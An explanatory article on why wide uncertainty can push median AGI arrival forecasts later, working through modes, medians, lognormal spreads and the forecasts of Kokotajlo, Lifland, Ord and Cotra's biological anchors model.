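# How wide uncertainty pushes median forecasts of artificial general intelligence later

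## What a single forecast year leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, and forecasters disagree by decades. The public mostly sees each forecast as a single year, but nearly all careful forecasters have in mind a range of possible dates, some likelier than others, and that year is one number taken from the range. Forecasters differ in which kind of number they report, so a reader who mistakes one kind for another can see a disagreement, or a change of mind, where there is little of either.

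### Reading a distribution of arrival dates

A probability distribution over arrival dates assigns each year a probability that AGI arrives in that year. The sum of these probabilities from today to a date *t* is the cumulative probability F(*t*), the chance that AGI has arrived by then. F(*t*) never falls as *t* gets later, and it approaches 100%, or a lower limit if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive.

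A percentile is the date at which F reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival, the 90th is the date by which she gives a 90% chance, and the range between them is her 80% interval. The median is the 50th percentile. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average date, weighted by probability.

On a symmetric bell curve, the mode, or peak, coincides with the median and mean. AGI forecasts are right-skewed, with a longer tail on the late side, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed by decades or centuries. More than half of the probability therefore usually lies after the peak, which puts the median later than the mode. The very late dates pull the mean later still.

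Suppose a forecaster considers eleven waiting times equally likely: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40 years. The mode is 2 years. The median, the sixth of the eleven, is 4. The mean is 99 ÷ 11 = 9 years, longer than eight of the eleven waits. If the 40 becomes 400, the mean rises to almost 42 years but the median stays at 4, because the median depends on how much probability lies late, not on how late it lies. If the 3 becomes 30 instead, one more of the eleven cases is late, and the median moves to 5 while the mode stays at 2.

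For the lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, there are exact formulas. If the median wait is *m*, the mode is *m*·exp(−σ²) and the mean is *m*·exp(σ²/2). With a median of 10 years and σ = 1, the mode comes at 3.7 years and the mean at 16.5. With σ = 0.5 they close in to 7.8 and 11.3. (Stranger shapes can break the order of mode, median and mean; the lognormal never does.)

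*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite mean arrival date. It gives two workable readings of a phrase like "a two-year timeline". One is the mean over futures in which AGI arrives, and the other is the median, which its author guesses most people intend. One reader replied that they usually think in modes, and that this makes timelines look shorter.

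### Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution

Few forecasters have published their full probability distribution as often as Daniel Kokotajlo. He founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, after breaking with OpenAI in mid-2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In March 2026, Toby Ord reproduced Kokotajlo's then-current distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It covers when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, and treats it as AGI.

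Kokotajlo's forecast curve peaked in 2028, the most likely year for AGI to arrive, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. The interval therefore extended three years before the median and more than 20 years after it.

Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's curve implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, with the remaining 24% spread over all later terms. Ord objects to single numbers because almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like "between 3 and 5", when the forecaster gives a 10% chance to less than one year and another 10% to more than 25. That objection seems right for this curve, since the median alone gives a listener no way to guess the tail.

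Kokotajlo's median has changed a lot. According to AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it was roughly 2070 in 2018 (a reconstruction from the 30% he then gave to 2040), 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025, 2028 in spring 2025, and December 2030 when the post appeared. His forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, he moved his median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put his near the middle of 2029. The main reason was faster growth in the length of coding task that AI systems can complete.

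In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as little changed and slightly shorter. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo's modal year had nevertheless moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and that his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. If the reader read the charts correctly, these changes are consistent with shorter timelines, because the peak of a distribution can move later while most of the distribution moves earlier. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes delay from regulation or a deliberate pause, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the curve that Ord showed.

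A much larger shift came in November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of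 the chance of TED-AI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

They published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Not everyone has followed them. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence behind such forecasts. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends would suggest. The episode shows how quickly a single number can go out of date. Kokotajlo's March median is a poor guide to what he believes now, though the forecast is still a good example of a skewed curve.

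### The most likely year and the median

The group's best-known work made it easy to confuse a modal year with a median, which can differ when a forecast is skewed. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027, meaning AI that does all coding at the company far faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. When Kokotajlo began drafting in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The scenario still used 2027, which by then was a modal year.

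The AI Futures Project says that newspapers including the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* later compared its old modal year, 2027, with medians from its new model, and concluded that the forecasters had pushed back their date. They had, but by less than that comparison suggests. In January 2026, Lifland's median was January 2035, seven or eight years after 2027. Lifland's earlier median was 2031, so the median had moved by about three and a half years if "2031" means the middle of that year. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

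The new model's website displayed another statistic that looks like a median. It was calculated by setting every input to its median value and running the model once, and the resulting date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs in which the inputs vary.

Lifland had published modes beside medians in May 2025, in an appendix to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement to the scenario. The figures all concern the superhuman coder and come from two versions of each of the forecast's two models.

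| Model | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

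In every row, the median falls one to three calendar years after the most likely year, and the 90th percentile falls a decade or more after the median. The May revision of the benchmarks-and-gaps model best shows what a single forecast year can leave out. Lifland's changes moved the median by fifteen months but barely moved the most likely year.

The ambiguity comes partly from the authors. In an August interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that on the most important points he and his coauthors had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and that for timelines one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

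### Generalist forecasters and insiders

Much of the public argument about AGI dates is between generalist forecasters and insiders. Generalist forecasters are known for accurate forecasts on many subjects, such as elections, wars and economic figures, and the best performers in forecasting tournaments are called "superforecasters". Insiders work at a frontier AI company or forecast AI full time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the weaknesses of each group. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they have products to sell and money to raise. Superforecasters have a record on near-term political events, but it may not carry over to a new technology decades away, and many of them know little about AI.

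The groups overlap. Lifland, for example, is a superforecaster who now forecasts AI for a living. Insiders also disagree with one another. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported in late November that Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

Still, the headline dates differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027, giving a mode rather than a median. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 in March 2026 and has since moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, the median in February 2026 was 2033. The superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed that spring, had a median of 2047, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. These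 forecasts use different definitions of AGI (the Metaculus one even requires robotic skills), so small gaps between them mean little.

In the spring of 2025, Lifland and the professional forecasters of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder, using the same definition. Lifland's median was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, a gap that Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, attributes to differing views of what it would take to get there. Lifland and Jurkovic also give the 10th percentiles, which were 2026 for Lifland and 2027 for FutureSearch. The gap grows from one year at the 10th percentile to three at the median, as if FutureSearch had much the same early expectations and a wider spread. But if each date means the middle of its year and the waits are measured from April 2025, FutureSearch's wait is about 1.8 times Lifland's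 at the 10th percentile and 1.6 times at the median, which looks more like one distribution with all the waits lengthened by a similar factor. Dates given to the nearest year are too coarse to show which description is right.

Some outside evidence suggests that the groups do expect different rates of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the past eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But this record does not by itself explain the two decades between medians, which could also reflect a difference in the width of generalists' and insiders' distributions.

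## When a wider distribution has a later median, and when it does not

Widening a distribution evenly around its median does not move the median, because no probability crosses it. If a forecaster becomes less certain and moves some of her early probability earlier and some of her late probability later, her distribution has longer tails but the same median. Anyone who argues that greater uncertainty gives a later median therefore has to say what stays fixed as the distribution widens, such as the chance of arrival in the next few years or the most likely year. Depending on what stays fixed, the median moves much later, slightly later, not at all, or earlier.

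Economists who study inequality use the term "median-preserving spread" for a widening that moves probability outward on both sides and leaves the median in place. *Inferring Inequality* (Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky, 2021) defines it for data in ordered categories, such as people's ratings of their own health. The wider distribution has the same median category as the narrower one, but more of its probability lies far from that category on both sides. In the paper's example, the narrower distribution has probabilities of 3/24, 6/24, 8/24, 4/24 and 3/24 in five successive categories, and the wider one has 7/24, 4/24, 4/24, 2/24 and 7/24. If the categories were five periods in which AGI might arrive, the wider forecast would more than double the chance of both the earliest and the latest period, but the median would stay in the middle period.

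In 1987, Mendelson described a family of spreads that widen a distribution while keeping a chosen percentile fixed. Median-preserving spreads are the case where that percentile is the 50th. Widening a forecast around its 10th percentile moves the median later, because every higher percentile moves later, while widening it around its 90th percentile moves the median earlier.

Calculating how far the median moves requires a specific distribution. Except for those from named forecasters, the worked figures below are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they assume a lognormal distribution because it makes the arithmetic easy. Waits run from the date of the forecast. If the median wait is *m*, each percentile is *m*·exp(σ*x*), where *x* is that percentile's position on a standard bell curve: −1.28 for the 10th, 0 for the 50th and +1.28 for the 90th. The 90th percentile is therefore exp(2.56σ)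 times the 10th, which is 3.6 times for σ = 0.5, 13 times for σ = 1 and 47 times for σ = 1.5.

### When the chance of early arrival stays fixed

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *p* of arrival within *t* years. Let *z* be the point on a standard bell curve with probability 1 − *p* below it, which is 1.28 when *p* is 10% and 0.67 when *p* is 25%. The date *t* lies *z* standard deviations before the median on the logarithmic scale, so *t* = *m*·exp(−σ*z*). Solving for the median gives

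*m* = *t*·exp(σ*z*).

With *t* and *p* fixed, the median grows exponentially with σ when *z* is positive. The table gives the median wait in years for four chances of arrival within four years.

| Chance of arrival within 4 years | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 14.4 | 27.3 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The top row is the clearest case of spread producing a late median. Two people who both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within four years can have medians almost 20 years apart. The person with σ = 1.5 gives it a 4% chance within two years and 25% within ten, while the person with σ = 0.5 gives it 0.4% and 71%. The two cumulative curves cross at year 4, and the one for the wider distribution is higher before then and lower afterward.

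The effect shrinks quickly as the early chance rises. At 25%, tripling σ adds a little over five years to the median instead of almost twenty, because year 4 is closer to the median. At 50%, year 4 is the median, and widening the distribution doesn't move it. Above 50%, widening makes the median earlier. Some members of Kokotajlo's group now give TED-AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, so widening their distributions while keeping that chance fixed would make their medians earlier.

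The formula also gives the spread that a given gap requires, σ = ln(*m*/*t*)/*z*. To get from a 10% chance within four years to a median wait of 24 years, σ must be about 1.4, which puts the 90th percentile at 144 years. Some people do hold forecasts about that wide. To get to the same median from a 25% chance within four years, σ must be almost 2.7. Such a forecaster would have to give a 10% chance to the next ten months and another 10% to waits of more than 700 years. A distribution with two peaks could fit both numbers more naturally. Someone might give 30% to current methods succeeding within a few years and otherwise expect a wait of decades. But general uncertainty does not lead to that forecast, which depends on a specific view about how AI will develop.

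One reader of Forethought's essay gave a 25% chance to the full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account made the reader's distribution slightly wider and its median later, but also raised the probability of very short timelines. Both changes can happen together if the distribution widens while the probability of arrival by some date before the median stays fixed. A lognormal distribution fitted to the reader's two figures has a σ of about 1.03. If σ rises to 1.3 and the chance within two and a half years stays at 25%, the median moves from five years to six, and the chance of arrival within one year rises from 6% to 8%.

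### When the most likely year stays fixed

Two forecasters may instead agree on the most likely year but differ in how uncertain they are. In a lognormal distribution, the median is the mode multiplied by exp(σ²), so it is only slightly later than the mode when the distribution is narrow but much later when it is wide. If the most likely wait is three years, the median wait is 3.9 years for σ = 0.5, 8.2 years for σ = 1 and 28.5 years for σ = 1.5.

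The mode lies σ standard deviations before the median on the logarithmic scale, so the chance of arrival by the most likely date also depends only on σ. It is 31% for σ = 0.5, 16% for σ = 1 and 7% for σ = 1.5. A forecaster with σ = 1.5 could call three years the most likely wait and still give odds of about 14 to 1 against AGI arriving that soon.

This effect comes entirely from the skew. Widening a symmetric bell curve around its mode moves neither the mode nor the median.

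A comment on Forethought's essay gives the example of a project whose planned steps add up to four months, while the planner's best estimate for the whole project is six months because something usually goes wrong. The commenter suggested that *AI 2027* was like the four-month plan. Its story followed the course its writers expected at each step, and their later medians allowed for delays that were each unlikely. If four months is the mode and six months the median of a lognormal distribution, then σ is about 0.64 and the chance of finishing within four months is 26%. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution is similar around its peak. He gave a 27% chance of arrival by the most likely year, which under the same assumption implies a σ of about 0.6 and a median wait roughly one and a half times the modal wait.

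How far the mode can be from the median before it misleads people is partly a matter of taste. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a critic in the same discussion, thought it fine to build a scenario on the modal year if that year lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the choice is disclosed. For a lognormal, the mode falls within that range only if σ is below about 1.04. Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on the scenario, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving that fast or faster. If the chance of arrival by the modal date is 20%, σ is about 0.84 and the median wait is twice the modal wait. Measured from April 2025, a modal date in mid-2027 would then imply a median in late 2029. That agrees with his remark that he and other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s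 or early 2030s.

### When the median stays fixed

One can also start from a late median and ask what wide uncertainty would mean for the years before it. For example, a median wait of 24 years from 2026 gives a median of 2050.

| σ | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | After more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 19% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 11.6% | 28% | 17% |

As the distribution widens, the chance of arrival within four years rises from about one in 6,000 to more than one in nine. Someone with a late median and wide uncertainty therefore has to take early arrival more seriously than someone with the same median and a narrow distribution.

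People who defend late medians sometimes overlook that "Nobody knows, so I say 2050" is a coherent position only if they also give a substantial chance to the next few years. A forecaster whose median is 2050 but who thinks a date before 2030 almost impossible has a fairly narrow distribution on the early side. Her median is late because she firmly believes AGI is far off. She may have good reasons for that belief, but she can't justify it by appealing to uncertainty.

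The width of an interval also doesn't show by itself which of two medians is later. Another reader of Forethought's essay quoted Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 80% intervals for artificial superintelligence, a milestone well beyond AGI. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo was less certain in both directions, since his interval starts a year earlier and ends 30 years later, but these dates alone don't show whose median was earlier.

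### Spread in years and spread in ratios

So far, "wider" has meant a larger σ, which measures proportional spread, the ratio between a late percentile of the waiting time and an early one. People who compare forecasts on a calendar usually look at calendar spread, the number of years between the percentiles. One forecast can be wider than another by the first measure and narrower by the second.

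If a forecaster doubles every waiting time in her distribution, the median wait and the spread in years both double, but the ratios between percentiles stay the same. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the 80% interval is about 3.3 times as long as the median wait, or 13 years for a median wait of four years and 40 years for a median wait of twelve. People with later medians will therefore tend to have wider intervals in years, even if they are no more uncertain relative to the median wait. A correlation between late medians and wide intervals in years does not show that the width made the medians late.

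Toby Ord's forecast is a good example. In Forethought's essay arguing that everyone should hold a broad distribution, he gave his own for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years. He gave the same median and much the same interval in July, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Measured from March 2026, his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were about 3, 12 and 100 years away, compared with about 1, 4 and 25 years for Kokotajlo's forecast of TED-AI.

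Ord describes his distribution as similar in shape to Kokotajlo's but broader. It is far broader in years, with an 80% interval of 97 years compared with Kokotajlo's 24, but hardly broader in ratios. Tripling Kokotajlo's percentiles gives 3, 12 and 75 years, which matches Ord's 10th percentile and median and falls somewhat short of his 90th. Lognormals fitted to each forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles have a σ of 1.26 for Kokotajlo and 1.37 for Ord.

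The two forecasts' 10th percentiles are two years apart (about 2027 and 2029), their medians are eight years apart (2030 and 2038), and their 90th percentiles are about 75 years apart. Tripling every wait produces this pattern, because tripling a short wait adds few years and tripling a long one adds many. A similar 10th percentile and a much later median can therefore come from stretching alone, with no change in proportional spread. They don't necessarily mean that the two men nearly agree about the near term and Ord is just less certain about the rest.

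Ord and Kokotajlo disagree about the near term. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Kokotajlo's median wait was four years, so he gave TED-AI more than an even chance within five. When two forecasters' corresponding percentiles come early, a two-year gap between them can hide a large disagreement about probability. Comparing the chances they give to the same period is a better test of whether they agree about the near future.

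The gap between two medians can be split into a spread effect, which comes from a difference in spread once some stated quantity is fixed, and a location difference, which would remain if both distributions had the same spread. If we measure spread proportionally and fix the 10th percentile, the spread effect between Ord and Kokotajlo is zero, because each man's median is four times his 10th percentile. All eight years between their medians are then a location difference. Using the σ fitted to the whole interval changes little. Widening Kokotajlo's fitted curve to Ord's σ, with the 10th percentile still at one year, would make its median about nine months later. Some of the location difference may come from the definitions, since Ord places his milestone "somewhere towards superintelligence", a higher bar than TED-AI. The rest is a disagreement about how long AI development will take.

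The same pattern appears in older forecasts. Ord shows three from 2023, in which Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord observes that the curves have "the same kind of shape, just stretched differently".

One reason to measure spread in years instead is that some causes of delay, such as the time needed to build a chip factory or pass a law, add years to the wait rather than multiply it. With an ordinary bell curve whose standard deviation is *s* years, the median is *t* + *zs*. If the chance of arrival within four years stays at 10%, standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 years give medians of 10.4, 16.8 and 29.6 years. But the widest curve puts 7% of its probability on dates that have already passed. A bell curve in years is therefore a poor fit for a wide forecast of an event that could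 come next year, though it works tolerably for a narrow forecast of a distant one.

Ratios are very sensitive to the shortest waits. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was 2027, which could be anywhere from 9 to 21 months after March 2026. Depending on the month, the wait until his 90th percentile is between 14 and 31 times the wait until his 10th. His curve is therefore only approximately similar to Ord's, and the exact match at the median is partly a coincidence of rounding.

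### Where real forecasts depart from the lognormal

A contributor to the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family* called the lognormal "a good first guess" for AGI but thought its tails were too small at both ends. Published forecasts support this criticism for the late tail. In a lognormal, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Forecasters' 90th percentiles are much later than this rule would predict from their medians and 10th percentiles.

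For example, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's forecast for an automated coder had a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The table compares the 90th percentiles given by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ord, each with the 90th percentile of a lognormal distribution that has the same 10th percentile and median. Waits are in years from the date of each forecast.

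| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile, lognormal | 90th percentile, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 |
| Lifland, automated coder | 1.5 | 6.5 | 28 | 59 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 3 | 12 | 48 | 100 |

The stated waits are 1.5 to just over 2 times as long as the lognormal ones. Ord gives a 10% chance of waiting more than a century, while the lognormal through his first two percentiles gives 2.5%. One reason for such a tail is that today's approach to AI may fail. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggested that if the growth of AI systems has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, AI may need further conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can say how long those would take.

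Contributors to the forum thread proposed several replacements for the lognormal, including the log-logistic, which has a similar shape but fatter tails at both ends. In July, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. A lognormal through his 10th percentile and median gives that about a 0.5% chance, and a log-logistic through the same two points gives it 1.2%. But the log-logistic puts only 3.4% of its probability beyond a century, still far below Ord's 10%. Another contributor suggested a mixture of lognormals, with one component for a world in which current methods suffice and another for a world in which they do not. Such a mixture can match Ord's forecast more closely.

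Kokotajlo's curve differs from the lognormal in the middle too. The chance he gave of arrival by the peak implies a σ of about 0.6, but his 10th percentile and median imply 1.1, and his median and 90th percentile imply 1.4. His distribution is more sharply peaked than any lognormal with equally long tails.

These departures affect the formulas less than one might expect. If the chance of arrival within *t* years stays fixed, the median depends only on the spread between *t* and the median, not on the length of the late tail. For example, when Lifland adjusted his model's results, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 but the median only from late 2030 to mid-2032. The early-probability formula should therefore use the σ fitted to the early side of a forecast. The three forecasters in the table are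 very similar on that side, with each median wait between 4 and 4.3 times the 10th percentile.

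## Uncertainty about how much computing power AGI needs

The lognormal curves above show how uncertain a forecaster is, but not why. In one long-standing family of forecasts, the uncertainty is about how much computing power AGI needs. These forecasts assume that AGI becomes possible once a company can afford enough computation to train it. Estimates of that amount differ by factors of trillions, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

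AI Futures Project traces the method to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reasoned similarly around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s.

### From a requirement to a date

The forecaster begins with a probability distribution over the computation needed to train AGI. She then forecasts the growth of effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the amount needed.

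If AGI needs *R* orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run so far, and effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, the wait is *R*/*g* years. When *R* is 6, the wait is six years if *g* is 1 and fifteen years if *g* is 0.4. A probability distribution over the requirement can be converted into one over arrival dates in the same way, because the chance that AGI has arrived by a date equals the chance that the requirement is no higher than the compute available on that date. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AGI needs at most four more orders of magnitude, and expects compute to grow that much in four years, therefore gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within four years.

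If computing power grows at a steady rate, each tenfold increase takes the same number of years. A symmetric bell curve over the orders of magnitude of compute AGI needs then becomes a symmetric curve over dates, and widening it around its centre does not change the median. The symmetry can break because the forecaster knows that the compute used so far has not produced AGI, and because growth may slow.

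### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed in *Biological Anchors*, his summary of the report, that such AI would have to be about as smart as a human.

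Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Her lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs during one human upbringing. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She centred the estimate a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. The game-playing system AlphaStar, for example, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

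Her highest anchor is the amount of computation performed over the course of evolution. She assumed that the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries, most of them as simple as a worm's, together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 10⁴¹ operations in total.

Cotra put estimates based on existing neural networks between these extremes. She assumed a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The amount of training data needed rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters. It also depends on what she called the horizon, the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A chatbot's choice of next word can be judged almost at once, but a skill such as running a long project might take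 months to judge. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to several years, which by itself spreads the computing requirement from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. Another anchor combines long horizons with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The table gives her weights. The central values for the neural-network and genome anchors come from the explanation of her report by Epoch AI.

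| Anchor | Central requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

To get dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, the largest training budgets would double every two years until they reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computation than every anchor implied. According to Epoch AI, the resulting probability that transformative AI would have arrived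 reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A rough calculation comes close to that median. Multiplied together, her assumptions give growth of about 2.5 times a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The midpoint of her weights falls among the medium-horizon estimates, about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Dividing 11.5 by 0.39 gives 29 years, and 29 years after 2020 is 2049. The match is partly luck, since her full model had faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once budgets reached their ceiling.

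The late median in Cotra's model came mostly from the centre of the computing requirement and the assumed rate of growth, so it owed more to the distribution's location than to its spread. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander reports that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The high and low anchors roughly cancel. The spread between them affects the tails, which include the 8% chance the model gave to dates before 2030 and the 22% it gave to dates after 2100.

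### What turned out to be wrong

Cotra was among the first to revise the forecast. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected.

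Alexander thinks the largest error was in the growth rate. He draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who took figures from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025 and for companies' plans over the next few years. On those figures, effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, because raw training compute grows 3.6 times and better algorithms make it three times as efficient. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve efficiency by only about 1.3 times a year. (Alexander puts the total growth she expected at 3.6 times a year, but this seems to be a slip, since her assumptions multiply to about 2.5.)

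Growth of 10.7 times a year is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's distribution take 11 years instead of 29, and the median moves from 2049 to 2031 with no change in the uncertainty about how much computing power AGI needs. Crox got a similar answer from Tom Davidson's more elaborate 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's median was in the early 2040s, and Crox found that the newer growth figures move it to 2030.

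Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent least time on. She relied mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that nobody has yet achieved. If she had used the 16 months unchanged, the rough calculation above would give about 2043. The rest of the error came from the study itself, because matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. Later research found that efficiency improves far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the easy gains.

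Some critics dispute that Cotra's estimate of the requirement was basically right. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute needed for AGI is the hard part of such a forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, distrusted the anchors from the start and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions whether even evolution gives a safe upper limit. Evolution gives one only if researchers can specify a set of AI designs that includes one capable of AGI and that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that.

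These criticisms are hard to settle before AGI exists. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but that is weak evidence that its estimate of the computing requirement is right. Progress since 2020 has at least ruled out some of the lower estimates. Alexander notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, without being AGI. He also doubts that AGI needs horizons of years, since people can split most long projects into shorter tasks.

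Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for rates such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Ranges centred on the same values would have widened the forecast without necessarily moving its median. Alexander says that the model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as current median forecasts imply, and a wider range of growth rates would have raised that chance.

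Later models still convert compute to dates but have replaced the biological estimates. AI Futures Project estimates the compute needed for its automated coder from measured trends in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. This estimate is still uncertain, but it is based on how actual AI systems perform.

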